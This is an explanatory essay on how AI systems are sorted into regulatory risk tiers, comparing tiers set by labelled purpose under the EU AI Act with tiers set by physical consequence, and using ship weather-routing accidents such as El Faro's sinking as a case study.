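# Misclassified AI risk: tiers set by labelled use and tiers set by physical consequence

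## What risk tiers are and how a system can land in the wrong one

A risk tier is a class in a law or policy that determines which duties apply to a system. For artificial intelligence (AI), these are mostly duties to test a product before sale, keep technical records, make sure a person can overrule the system, and tell the authorities when it causes harm. A company may have to do all of these for a product in a heavy tier and none of them for a product in the lightest tier.

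Since 2019, Canada's federal government has required any of its projects that automate a decision about people to first complete a questionnaire, and the score puts the system on one of four levels. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026), Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV, which covers matters such as immigration and parole, requires outside peer review, live human override and annual recertification.

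Regulators sort systems into risk tiers because they cannot inspect everything. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of this approach to Britain in the 1990s, when industry complained of over-regulation and officials wanted to focus their effort where it mattered most. Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks in any such regime: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, put it in a category, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. A system can therefore land in the wrong tier because someone sorted it badly, or because the people who drew up the categories did not consider those it harms.

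Three sets of rules dominate discussion of AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first comprehensive AI law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework that organisations use to manage the risks of their own systems. Laboratories such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind write frontier safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as protocols that specify what a developer will do when its systems reach set thresholds.

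### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines the basic vocabulary of risk, which is not specific to AI. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wet floor that could cause a broken wrist. Severity is how bad the harm is. The probability of harm depends on exposure (whether anyone is in the hazard's way), whether a hazardous event happens, and whether people can still avoid or limit the damage. Risk combines probability with severity. The 2021 lexicon from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, also counts economic loss as harm, so two officials can use the same word and reach different totals.

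For software, an error is a hazardous event, and the error rate alone is a poor measure of the risk. A program that books meeting rooms and one that calculates drug doses for a hospital's infusion pumps could each be wrong once in every thousand outputs, but the dosing errors could do far more harm.

| | Room booking | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors per year, at 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
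| Share that reach a live booking or a patient's pump (exposure) | 100% | 50% |
| Share of those that nobody catches in time | 50% | 4% |
| Harmful events per year | 500 | 20 |
| Average severity per event | €20 | €50,000 |
| Expected harm per year | €10,000 | €1,000,000 |

The hospital staff catch nearly all the errors that reach them. The hospital has one twenty-fifth as many harmful events as the office, but its expected harm is still a hundred times greater.

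The last row follows a standard formula, which multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds up the results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write it as the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all events E. They also show that the probability depends on which event is chosen. For the dose program, it is correct both that a single output has a 1 in 50,000 chance of harming a patient and that the program is almost certain to harm at least one patient in the course of a year.

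Rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose a third program controls a flood barrier, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that does €100 million of damage. Its expected harm is €10,000 a year, the same as the booking program's. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk. They describe an alternative "severity-first" method, in which the regulator sets a threshold on severity and only then estimates probability. Money is also a crude measure of some of these harms. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights.

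### Three ways to sort

Use-based tiering sorts a system by the purpose its provider states for it. (The provider supplies the system under its own name; the deployer uses it.) Building rules often work the same way, with stricter fire requirements for a room the owner registers as a bedroom than for one registered as a storeroom. The sorting depends on a description that the provider usually writes before anyone runs the system. The AI Act's term for this description is "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues for sorting by field of application rather than by test scores, with one tier for fields where human intervention is crucial and another for fields where users can decide for themselves, given suitable disclaimers.

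Capability-based tiering sorts a model by what it can do, or by a proxy for that. Many countries similarly tie motorcycle licences to engine power, regardless of what the motorcycle is used for. Laboratory policies mostly take this approach, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. It relies on test results and training compute (the amount of calculation used to make the model), and the developer holds both. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), developers can measure compute before training starts, but its link to capability changes as algorithms become more efficient, so it should set a minimum tier and never a maximum. Benchmarks, which are scored sets of test tasks, measure capability more directly, but they become less useful when the questions leak into training data or when all the leading models score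 near the top. Evaluations that test directly for dangerous abilities give a regulator the most information, but they are also the most expensive.

Consequence-based tiering sorts a system by how bad the results could be if it fails or makes an error. Regulators commonly class dams this way, by what lies downstream, so a small dam above a school can be in a higher tier than a huge one above empty land. Whoever assigns the tier has to know where the system runs, who its errors could affect, what backups exist and how similar systems have failed. Much of this is known by the deployer and by specialists in the deployer's trade, and the provider may never learn it.

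Most real schemes mix these keys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tiers for general-purpose AI rest on a combination of capabilities, impact, compute, reach and other factors. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the AI Act combines categories of use with a compute threshold for general-purpose models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes four axes and gives a system the highest tier that any of them indicates. This rule makes a low-risk label less useful to a provider, but it will also put some harmless systems in higher tiers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) links the keys more tightly. For risks of misuse, where a person causes harm with an AI system's help, it proposes expected harm as the basic quantity and feeds benchmark scores into a risk model as evidence of capability.

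### What makes a tier wrong

A system's tier can be wrong because it breaks the scheme's own rule or because it doesn't match the harm the system could actually do. Suppose a hospital puts software that sets treatment in the heavy tier and software that runs the office or the building in the light one.

An application error occurs when someone misapplies the scheme's own rule and puts a system in the wrong tier. For example, a clerk at the hospital sees that the dose program runs inside a spreadsheet, mistakes it for office software and files it in the light tier. The policy was clear enough, and a second reader would correct the mistake.

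In a coverage gap, the person classifying a system applies the rule correctly, but the tier still does not match the stakes. For example, a hospital might buy a program that orders blood samples for processing to keep the laboratory's machines busy. The program does not decide anyone's treatment, so the clerk files it in the light tier, as the policy requires. It then delays a sepsis patient's sample by three hours. Reading the policy more carefully would not have prevented this, so the policy itself has to change. Software that picks a ship's course to save fuel can be misclassified for the same reason, since a bad course can take the ship into a storm.

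Strategic labelling means describing a system so that it falls into a lighter tier. For example, the maker of the dose program leaves the code unchanged but reprints its brochure to call the product "a reference tool for staff training", while its sales team still demonstrates it at the bedside. If the policy counts sales practice as evidence of purpose, the clerk who assigned the light tier has made an application error, and the hospital can correct the filing. If the policy counts only the brochure, the filing is correct and the policy has a coverage gap.

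In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied application errors by giving 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff a web questionnaire based on the AI Act's categories. Eleven of them classified a real project of their own while the researchers watched, and 67 worked alone. Definitions caused much of the trouble. "Safety component", roughly a part whose failure endangers people or property, is defined differently in the AI Act and in EU machinery law, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition can misclassify a system without noticing. Systems with many functions or undecided features were harder to classify than those with a clear purpose. Some people chose too high a tier because they answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, instead of considering its intended use. Of the 67 who worked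 alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The study helps explain where errors come from, but it was not designed to measure how often people chose the wrong tier, and all its participants had the same employer.

The evidence for strategic labelling is thinner, but the motive is clear. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines for breaking it run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. Both figures give companies a reason to obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, which the paper calls "avoision". It gives an example from the car industry, where Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a "light truck" under US environmental rules and so escape the heavier requirements for passenger cars. The paper found little documented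 avoision of the AI Act itself, which was still new, and much of its catalogue of avoision tactics is informed conjecture.

A provider can also label a system strategically by manipulating how it calculates risk, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider that counts only the harms it has already observed, and deliberately collects little data, will estimate both the probability of harm and the risk at zero without putting anything false on the form. Outsiders would have trouble catching this because providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny, a criticism by the legal scholar Martin Ebers that *Bounding the Black Box* repeats.

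Coverage gaps are the most contestable of the three, because anyone who alleges one needs a standard from outside the scheme. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no major framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, and ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by society's current values. Fry argues that risk categories reflect whose interests their authors took seriously, and that nobody can calculate the probability of harm for some AI technologies. These are fair objections to any claim of precision, but they leave room for a more modest test. If two systems can kill people in the same way and with similar likelihood, but the law requires testing for only one, the people who wrote the law should explain why.

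### Too light and too heavy

Under-classification puts a system in too light a tier and leaves a danger unchecked, while over-classification wastes effort and can keep a useful product off the market. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026) quotes a 2021 study prepared for the European Commission, which put the first-year cost of AI Act compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 in a firm of 50 people. Suppose, for illustration, that the heavy tier halves expected harm. It would then prevent €500,000 of harm a year from the dose program, which is worth the cost. It would prevent only €5,000 a year from the booking program, and a small firm might sensibly give up that product. The figure for the flood-barrier program is also €5,000, which is a good reason not to set tiers by expected harm alone.

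Over-classification also burdens regulators, because reviewing needless files takes time from those that matter. Estimates of how many systems will be high-risk differ. In 2021 the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. Two years later, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) used the draft texts of the Act to classify a sample of systems, rating 18 per cent as high-risk and another 40 per cent as unclear. The appliedAI Institute for Europe has since assessed 628 German start-ups, using a language model and then legal reviewers. It set 69 aside because public descriptions were incomplete or the classification depended on technical details and the place of deployment. It rated 142 of the remaining 559, or 25.4 per cent, as high-risk.

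The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German start-ups, but the two counted different things. The Commission counted applications, while the institute counted companies and gave each the tier of its riskiest product. The institute's data covered 2,451 uses of AI. If each of the 142 companies had only one high-risk use, about 6 per cent of uses would be high-risk, which is inside the Commission's range. The true share could be much higher, but it cannot be worked out from the headline figure.

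A company whose system is placed in too strict a tier pays the extra compliance costs, so it has a strong reason to report the error. The opposite error is harder to notice because nobody had to test the system or log its failures. Few records exist, and the first evidence that the system belonged in a higher tier may be an accident.

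## How ship-routing software can put a vessel in danger

Shipping is a good place to look for accidents of this kind because governments investigate the serious ones and publish their findings. Weather routing means choosing a ship's course and speed based on forecasts, the ship's behaviour in waves, fuel use and schedule. The captain, or master, makes the final decision, often with help from a program on board or a company ashore.

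Shipping companies use routing software largely to save fuel. This usually keeps ships out of storms too, because pushing into high waves burns more fuel. But the cheapest route can pass close to bad weather, where a small forecast error may put the ship inside it.

### From forecast to route

A routing program starts from a forecast of wind, waves and currents. The cargo ship El Faro had one such program, the Bon Voyage System (BVS), aboard when it sank in a hurricane in 2015. According to the US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), BVS displayed winds, swell, currents and air pressure as layers on a chart. Crews could also enter their ship's speed and fuel consumption and ask for the best route.

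The program then needs a model of the ship to predict its fuel use and its motion in waves. In parametric rolling, passing waves make the ship alternately more and less stable, and violent rolls can build up within a minute or two. The risk is greatest when the ship meets about two waves in each natural roll period, the time it takes to roll from one side to the other and back.

How often it meets them depends on its speed. In deep water a wave travels at about 3 knots for each second of its period T (the time between crests). A ship moving at V knots therefore meets a new crest every T_E seconds, where

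T_E = 3T² / (3T + V cos α)

and α is the angle between the ship's heading and the direction the waves come from. Suppose a ship with a roll period of 20 seconds heads straight into waves with a period of 12 seconds. At 18 knots it meets a crest every 8 seconds. At 7 knots it meets one every 10 seconds, exactly half its roll period, so a master who slows down to ease the ship's motion could bring on the rolling. Some software makes this kind of check. The container ship APL England had a module that combined forecasts with a hydrodynamic model and data from the ship, according to the ATSB's *Loss of containers overboard from APL England* (2022), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau.

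The software then scores each possible route using a formula called a cost function. A simple one adds the price of the fuel to the cost of arriving late, and rules out any route on which waves or rolling would exceed a limit. The limits vary by customer. The ATSB's *Loss of containers overboard from YM Efficiency* (2020) lists the limits that the routing company Weathernews used for ships of the Yang Ming line. Weathernews staff advised the shortest route unless they expected high waves. Above 4 metres they considered a change of speed, above 6 metres a diversion, and above 8 metres sheltering or drifting until the weather passed.

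A routing program can divide the ocean into a grid and score each leg for the time the ship would reach it. It discards legs that break a limit and looks for the cheapest route through the rest. Suppose the direct route burns 400 tonnes of fuel in forecast waves of up to 5.5 metres, while a detour burns 430 tonnes in 3-metre waves. With a wave limit of 6 metres and fuel at $600 a tonne, the program picks the direct route and saves $18,000. If the waves turn out to be 7 metres high, the ship is in conditions the limit was meant to exclude.

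Searching for the cheapest route makes the software more likely to send a ship into dangerous conditions. Forecasts predict conditions that are too rough in some places and too mild in others, and a program that compares thousands of routes by cost will tend to pick those where the forecast is too mild. A safety margin helps, but it uses more fuel on every voyage.

Finally, the master receives a recommended course and speed and decides whether to follow them. Yang Ming's procedures encouraged masters to use the routing service but required them to gather and analyse weather information independently.

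Machine learning can now be used at most of these steps. Michael O'Brien of StormGeo, as the supplier of BVS is now called, said at a webinar on voyage planning held by the trade publisher Riviera in November 2025 that AI weather models were now the most accurate, though not perfect. He said that AI could also learn how a ship performs in different seas, and could combine charts, warnings and forecasts into an optimised voyage, which navigation experts and the master would then check. In a poll of the audience, 73 per cent were somewhat comfortable with AI influencing routing decisions if a person validated them, and 7 per cent were very comfortable and already using it. The audience may not be typical of the industry.

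More accurate forecasts should make routing safer. The learned ship model is a greater worry because masters avoid severe weather, so records of past voyages contain few examples of it. The model may predict fuel use very well in ordinary seas but predict the ship's roll poorly in a storm.

In *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026), Anil Kumar Korupoju, a surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping, lists fuel optimisation among the clearly defined uses in which AI already brings measurable benefits. He contrasts these uses with collision-awareness systems, which have become part of a ship's safety arrangements and need independent checks. He also argues that any AI that influences safety should meet the standards for safety-critical systems. A fuel optimiser that chooses the ship's course is both a fuel-saving tool and a system that influences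 safety.

### Old storm data and the loss of El Faro

Even a good forecast goes out of date. Suppose a storm is moving at 10 knots towards a ship's planned route, and the routing file shows where the storm was six hours ago. The storm is now 60 nautical miles closer to the route than the file shows. If the file puts it 150 miles away and the company wants 100 miles of clearance, the route passes the check, although the real distance is 90 miles. If the master doesn't open the file for another six hours, the storm will by then be 30 miles from the route.

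Routing files usually include the storm's predicted track, so a program can move the storm forward along that track to allow for the delay. This works well if the storm behaves as predicted, but if it has turned or strengthened unexpectedly, only a newer forecast will help.

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on the evening of 29 September 2015. It sank on the morning of 1 October, close to the centre of Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recovered 26 hours of sound from the ship's bridge. The recording shows in unusual detail what weather information the crew had and how they used it.

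El Faro's officers had two main sources of storm information. Sat-C, a satellite terminal on the bridge, printed text advisories from the National Hurricane Center with little delay. BVS, the routing software, plotted the centre's storm data on a chart, which was easier to read, and the captain favoured it throughout the voyage. The supplier emailed him the BVS files. According to the NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, the storm data in these files typically lagged other sources by six hours, and there was a further delay until he downloaded each file.

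US Coast Guard investigators traced the first delay to the supplier's processing time of about nine hours and to its delivery schedule. The supplier sent each file with the previous hurricane advisory just as a new advisory was due. The NTSB's timeline is detailed enough to calculate the total delay for four of the files.

| Captain downloaded the file | Supplier had sent it | Advisory with the same storm data | Age of the storm data |
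|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept, 6:08 am | 30 Sept, 5:04 am | 29 Sept, 4:51 pm | 13 h 17 min |
| 30 Sept, 5:47 pm | 30 Sept, 5:03 pm | 30 Sept, 10:56 am | 6 h 51 min |
| 1 Oct, 4:45 am | 30 Sept, 11:04 pm | 30 Sept, 4:54 pm | 11 h 51 min |
| 1 Oct, 6:09 am | 1 Oct, 5:02 am | 30 Sept, 10:53 pm | 7 h 16 min |

The storm data in the first file was especially old because the supplier had mistakenly repeated it from the previous file. The captain and chief mate had this file in front of them that morning when they chose a new course slightly further south.

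Joaquin was moving at only about 5 knots that night, so a six-hour delay would misplace it by about 30 miles. The outdated forecasts probably did more harm than the outdated position. Joaquin was hard to forecast. The Coast Guard heard that the hurricane centre's three-day forecast for the morning of 1 October had misplaced the storm by 536 miles and put its winds 80 knots too low. The one-day forecast was off by 62 miles and 30 knots. Because the forecasts were improving quickly, a captain who relied on an old one lost more accuracy than usual.

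The officers on the bridge had newer information. Shortly after 11 pm the third mate telephoned the captain, who had left the bridge about three hours earlier. Weener (2018) told a US House committee in *Examination of Reports on the El Faro Marine Casualty* that the mate warned they would be 22 miles from the storm's centre by 4 am and suggested turning south. The second mate called at 1:20 am with a similar suggestion. The captain kept to his course both times. He returned to the bridge at 4:09 am and downloaded the third file in the table, and within two minutes a new advisory placed the centre 11 miles from the ship. He remarked that his sources disagreed about the position of the storm's centre.

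Another NTSB board member, Dinh-Zarr (2018), told the US Senate in *Are We Ready for the Next Hurricane Season?* that the captain probably did not realise the satellite messages were more current. BVS had an option to send him a revised storm track within about an hour of each advisory, but nobody had switched it on. TOTE, the ship's operator, had no effective training programme for the software.

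The wind made El Faro lean to starboard, and seawater entered a cargo hold through an open hatch. Cars broke loose in the hold, and one or more probably struck a seawater pipe, which let in water faster than the pumps could remove it. The captain turned the ship to make it lean the other way so the crew could deal with the flooding. That lean probably made the engine's oil pump draw in air, and the engine shut down. The ship could no longer steer into the waves, and more water came in through open ventilation ducts.

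The NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to do enough to avoid the hurricane, his reliance on outdated weather data and his delay in calling the crew to their emergency stations. It also blames poor teamwork on the bridge and TOTE's inadequate oversight and safety management, and lists the flooding, the loss of propulsion and the lack of a damage-control plan as contributing factors. The ship's open lifeboats were unsuitable for the conditions. FreightWaves' *NTSB releases final report on El Faro investigation* quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the ship "was not destined to sink". He thought the crew might have prevented the accident even in that storm if they had known more about the hatches, the flooding and the danger of a prolonged list.

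BVS was not AI, and its old data were one of several causes of the accident. The captain and chief mate chose the route themselves and entered their waypoints into the program. The accident shows how a planning aid can mislead an experienced master, but it is weak evidence that route optimisers send ships into storms. Routing advice might have saved the ship. *Captain's Decision-making and Actions* (Kucharski, 2017), a presentation to the NTSB, lists a contracted weather-routing service among the tools that could have helped the captain.

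### Container losses

Several investigations concern ships that had routing advice. In January 2021 the Danish ship Maersk Essen lost 689 containers in the Pacific on a route that its master had altered several times on Weathernews's recommendation. Two days before the accident, Weathernews advised him to turn further south and speed up to 18 knots. According to the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Marine accident report on Maersk Essen's loss of cargo* (2022), he changed course but not speed. No berth was free in Los Angeles until 28 January, and he feared that the ship would run short of fresh water if it arrived early and had to wait at anchor.

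At about 6 am on the day of the accident, the ship rolled 15 degrees to each side. Soon afterwards, Weathernews emailed a warning of worsening weather, which the chief officer planned to pass on to the master after an 8 am meeting. Heavy rolling returned at 8:04, and the containers fell a few minutes later. Nobody can be sure that sailing at 18 knots would have prevented this. But a router chooses course and speed together, and a master who accepts only one is following a plan that the router never assessed. The journalist Linington (2022) reported that the Danish board later called for more reliable tools on board to warn of parametric rolling.

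YM Efficiency lost 81 containers off the Australian coast in June 2018, in seas higher than forecast. For 10 pm on the night of the accident, Weathernews predicted 2-metre seas and a 2-metre swell, which combine to a wave height of about 2.8 metres. Around midnight, the crew recorded 6-metre seas and a 5-metre swell. Half an hour later, buoys off the nearby port of Newcastle measured a combined height of 4.6 to 4.8 metres. These measurements exceeded Yang Ming's 4-metre threshold, but the forecast did not.

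But Weathernews had given the master a stronger warning two days earlier and had telephoned to make sure he received it. The ATSB could not establish why the ship rolled so heavily. It attributed the loss mainly to how the containers were stacked, with weights that produced forces beyond the limits in the ship's cargo manual.

Wave height may also be the wrong thing to limit. In October 2021 ZIM Kingston lost 109 containers off western Canada while drifting and waiting for a berth. Tests with a scale model showed that parametric rolling could begin in waves only 2.6 metres high, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Loss of containers overboard and subsequent fire*. Routing advice was not the issue in that accident, but software with only a 4-metre wave limit would allow a route through 2.6-metre waves even if the ship's speed and heading made it likely to roll. Location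 can matter as well. After MSC Zoe lost 342 containers in the North Sea in 2019, the Dutch Safety Board advised against large container ships using the southern route past the Wadden Islands in north-westerly storms, according to Baird Maritime's *Dutch Safety Board publishes report on loss of containers from MSC Zoe*.

The APL England accident comes closest to a case of fuel optimisation. The ship lost 50 containers south-east of Sydney in May 2020, after slowing to about 7 knots in high seas. Its master told the ATSB that he had come to rely on the ship's routing software more than on other sources of weather information. The company's shore support centre had sent him a fuel-saving route plan for the Australian coast. It also sent daily forecasts showing the bad weather ahead, but it gave specific advice on avoiding heavy weather only when a master asked. The ATSB found no evidence that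 this master had asked.

That arrangement makes sense if fuel planning and storm avoidance are separate services, but both concern the same course and speed. Even so, the investigators did not list the fuel plan as a cause. Corrosion had severely weakened the fittings that held the containers, and the crew had not followed the company's heavy-weather procedures. Those procedures included a simple calculation that would have shown the risk of parametric rolling.

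None of these investigations describes the routing software or service as AI. They show how routing advice can go wrong, but not whether machine learning will make such failures more or less common.

### The example router

Suppose a company ashore (the provider) sells an AI routing service to container lines (the deployers). Its brochure and instructions describe the product as fuel optimisation and make no claim about safety. The router uses a machine-learned weather forecast and a model of each ship trained on records of its past voyages. Every six hours it looks for the course and speed that would burn the least fuel while getting the ship to port on time and keeping it out of forecast waves above 6 metres, then emails the result to the ship. It has no connection to the rudder or the engine, and the master may reject any route.

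Most errors in ship-routing software would waste fuel or make a ship late. A more serious error could send hundreds of containers overboard and injure crew members. The worst credible failure is the loss of a ship with everyone aboard, about 25 people on a ship like Maersk Essen or APL England. This could happen if the software misplaced a storm and sent a route that looked normal, the master accepted it, and the ship then lost power and flooded in heavy seas. Such a loss would be rare, because most ships survive storms and an alert crew would have several chances to turn away. However, El Faro sank even though its crew had those chances and a newer forecast was on the bridge.

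## Intended purpose and the EU list of high-risk uses

The AI Act divides AI systems into four tiers. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires the makers of some others, such as chatbots, to tell people they are dealing with AI, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers certain regulated products and their safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined "safety component" in July 2026. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose appears on a list in Annex III. This list assigns systems to the high-risk tier almost entirely by use, and the duties for systems on it apply from 2 December 2027.

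Under Article 3(12), the provider's description of the intended purpose also covers "the specific context and conditions of use". Foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition. The provider therefore sets the purpose, and usually the tier, before the system goes on sale.

The most detailed account of how this works is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. In September the Commission still described the text as a draft on its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. That month the European Partnership for Democracy, in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), expected the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

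### Eight areas and a closed list

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a short list of specific uses, and a system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes one of them. The difference between a listed use and an unlisted one can be small, as the following examples show. They come from the draft guidelines and from the European Commission's first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

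| Subject | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Searching camera footage for a suspect's face | Checking a traveller's face against their own passport |
| Credit | Scoring an individual | Scoring a company, even if its owner personally backs the loan |
| Insurance | Pricing life and health cover | Pricing car and home cover |
| Crime | Profiling people in a police investigation | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
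| Elections | Targeting political adverts at voters | A general recommender system that also shows political content |

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a system with no listed purpose cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). The European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk by this route. The phrase comes from a passage about human supervision, where the point is that a provider cannot reach a lighter tier by having a person approve each output, because the person does not change the system's purpose. But the same rule also excludes other facts, including how much damage the system could do. A provider who follows the Annex III steps of the checklist in the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* never has to estimate how bad a failure would be.

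Under the entry on elections, a high-risk system must aim to influence voters and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". EPD reports that the draft excludes general recommender systems while acknowledging that they "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". A system that aims to influence votes is high-risk whether or not it succeeds, so a campaign chatbot that persuades nobody is in a higher tier than a video feed that unintentionally sways thousands of people. The platform running the feed may still have duties under other law. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their algorithms.

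The example router's intended purpose is not on the Annex III list. The critical-infrastructure entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities, but not shipping. If the provider rewrote its brochure to promise that the router "keeps your crews out of dangerous seas", that might affect whether the router is a safety component under Article 6(1). The router would still fall outside Annex III, because no listed use involves keeping ships out of storms.

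### Safeguards against false labels

A provider describes its own product's purpose, so it could write a description that avoids a high-risk classification. The Act and the draft guidelines contain several safeguards against this. Sales material counts as evidence of purpose, alongside the manual and the contract. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable.

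A disclaimer alone doesn't keep a tool out of the high-risk tier. Suppose a company sells a document-scoring tool under terms of service that forbid its use in hiring, but a video on its website shows the tool ranking CVs. The tool is high-risk because the video presents hiring as a use, despite the terms. The same rule would apply to the maker of the hospital dose program, who reprinted the brochure but continued the bedside demonstrations.

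A product's behaviour can also affect its classification. Under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot stays outside the elections entry if it tells users that it cannot give voting advice. EPD understands the draft to mean that a chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voter-advice tool, which is on the high-risk list, but complains that this point is hard to find in the text.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts. Where several AI systems together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission would assess them as one system. If one module reads job applications, another scores them and a third sorts the scores, the sorting module does not avoid the classification just because sorting is trivial. A part falls outside the high-risk category only if it is separable and contributes nothing to the decision.

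Article 25 covers systems that were described honestly when sold but whose purpose later changes. A deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies this rule to multi-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, whose users may take on those duties if they use the tool for a high-risk purpose.

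Classifying systems by intended purpose can produce odd results. Suppose a container line starts using the example router to score its captains and decide whom to promote. Managing workers is a listed use, so the line may have to meet the full high-risk requirements. This would be because the router could affect a captain's career, regardless of the chance that it sends the captain into a storm.

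Authorities can also overrule a provider's classification. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) can re-examine a system if it has good reason to doubt the classification. It can order the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get round the rules. According to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*, this power covers only systems that the provider has classed as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)", an exemption for minor tasks. A system with no listed purpose doesn't need that exemption, so the power would not cover it. An authority could presumably still challenge a provider who wrongly claimed that its system was off the list, since the draft guidelines give authorities a general role in supervising classification.

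Even if every one of these safeguards worked perfectly, the router would stay out of the high-risk tier under the EU list. The authorities would read all the sales material and find an accurate description of a fuel optimiser. They would assess the weather forecast, the ship model and the route search as one system, which would still have no listed purpose. The container lines would use it exactly as the provider intended. With no application error or strategic labelling, the authorities would have nothing to correct. The safeguards help to ensure that the label is true, so they cannot close a coverage gap, where the label is already true.

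### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose is not classed as high-risk if it does one of four kinds of work. The examples are adapted from the draft guidelines.

| Kind of work | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
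| Finding patterns in past decisions | Spotting inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Proposing an outcome in a live case |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means processing their personal data automatically in order to evaluate them.

The European Commission's *Article 6* first describes the exemption in terms of consequences. It covers systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", including those that do not materially influence a decision. Under the draft guidelines, however, nobody assesses that risk separately. A system that meets one of the four conditions may be exempt even though "certain risks might remain".

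Suppose the visa-filing tool puts a medical report in the wrong folder and the official never sees it. The applicant could suffer badly, but the tool's task would still be procedural. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, and the provider has to consider whether the system materially influences the decision. Even so, all four conditions describe what the provider intends the system to do, so the exemption still sorts systems by use, only more finely.

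It also only moves systems out of the high-risk tier. Annex III has no matching provision that would move an unlisted system into the tier because its failures could kill someone.

Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down why the exemption applies and enter the system in an EU database. The router's provider has to do neither, because its product is not on the list. An authority checking for dubious exemptions can start with the database, but it has no equivalent place to look for dangerous systems that the list omits.

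### How the list can grow

The Commission considers severity when deciding whether to add a use to the list. Article 7 allows it to add one by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if the new use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission must consider factors such as how widely people are likely to use the system and how much harm it has done or could do. The Act's preamble mentions both severity and probability. The EU therefore weighs consequences when it writes the list, and providers then apply the list by purpose, which is a sensible division of labour as long as the EU keeps the list up to date.

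But Article 7 also requires the new use to belong to one of the eight existing areas. The nearest area for ship routing is critical infrastructure, and the Commission would have to argue that a merchant ship in mid-ocean is part of it. If that argument failed, adding the router would take new legislation, however severe the potential harm. The Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

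In its first annual review of the listed uses, published in May 2026, the European Commission proposed no additions. Many member states thought changes were premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The Commission had consulted the public in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses. About 20 per cent of respondents wanted to add uses, broaden existing ones or add new areas. Several suggested that the critical-infrastructure entry should cover systems that keep infrastructure running reliably, as well as safety components.

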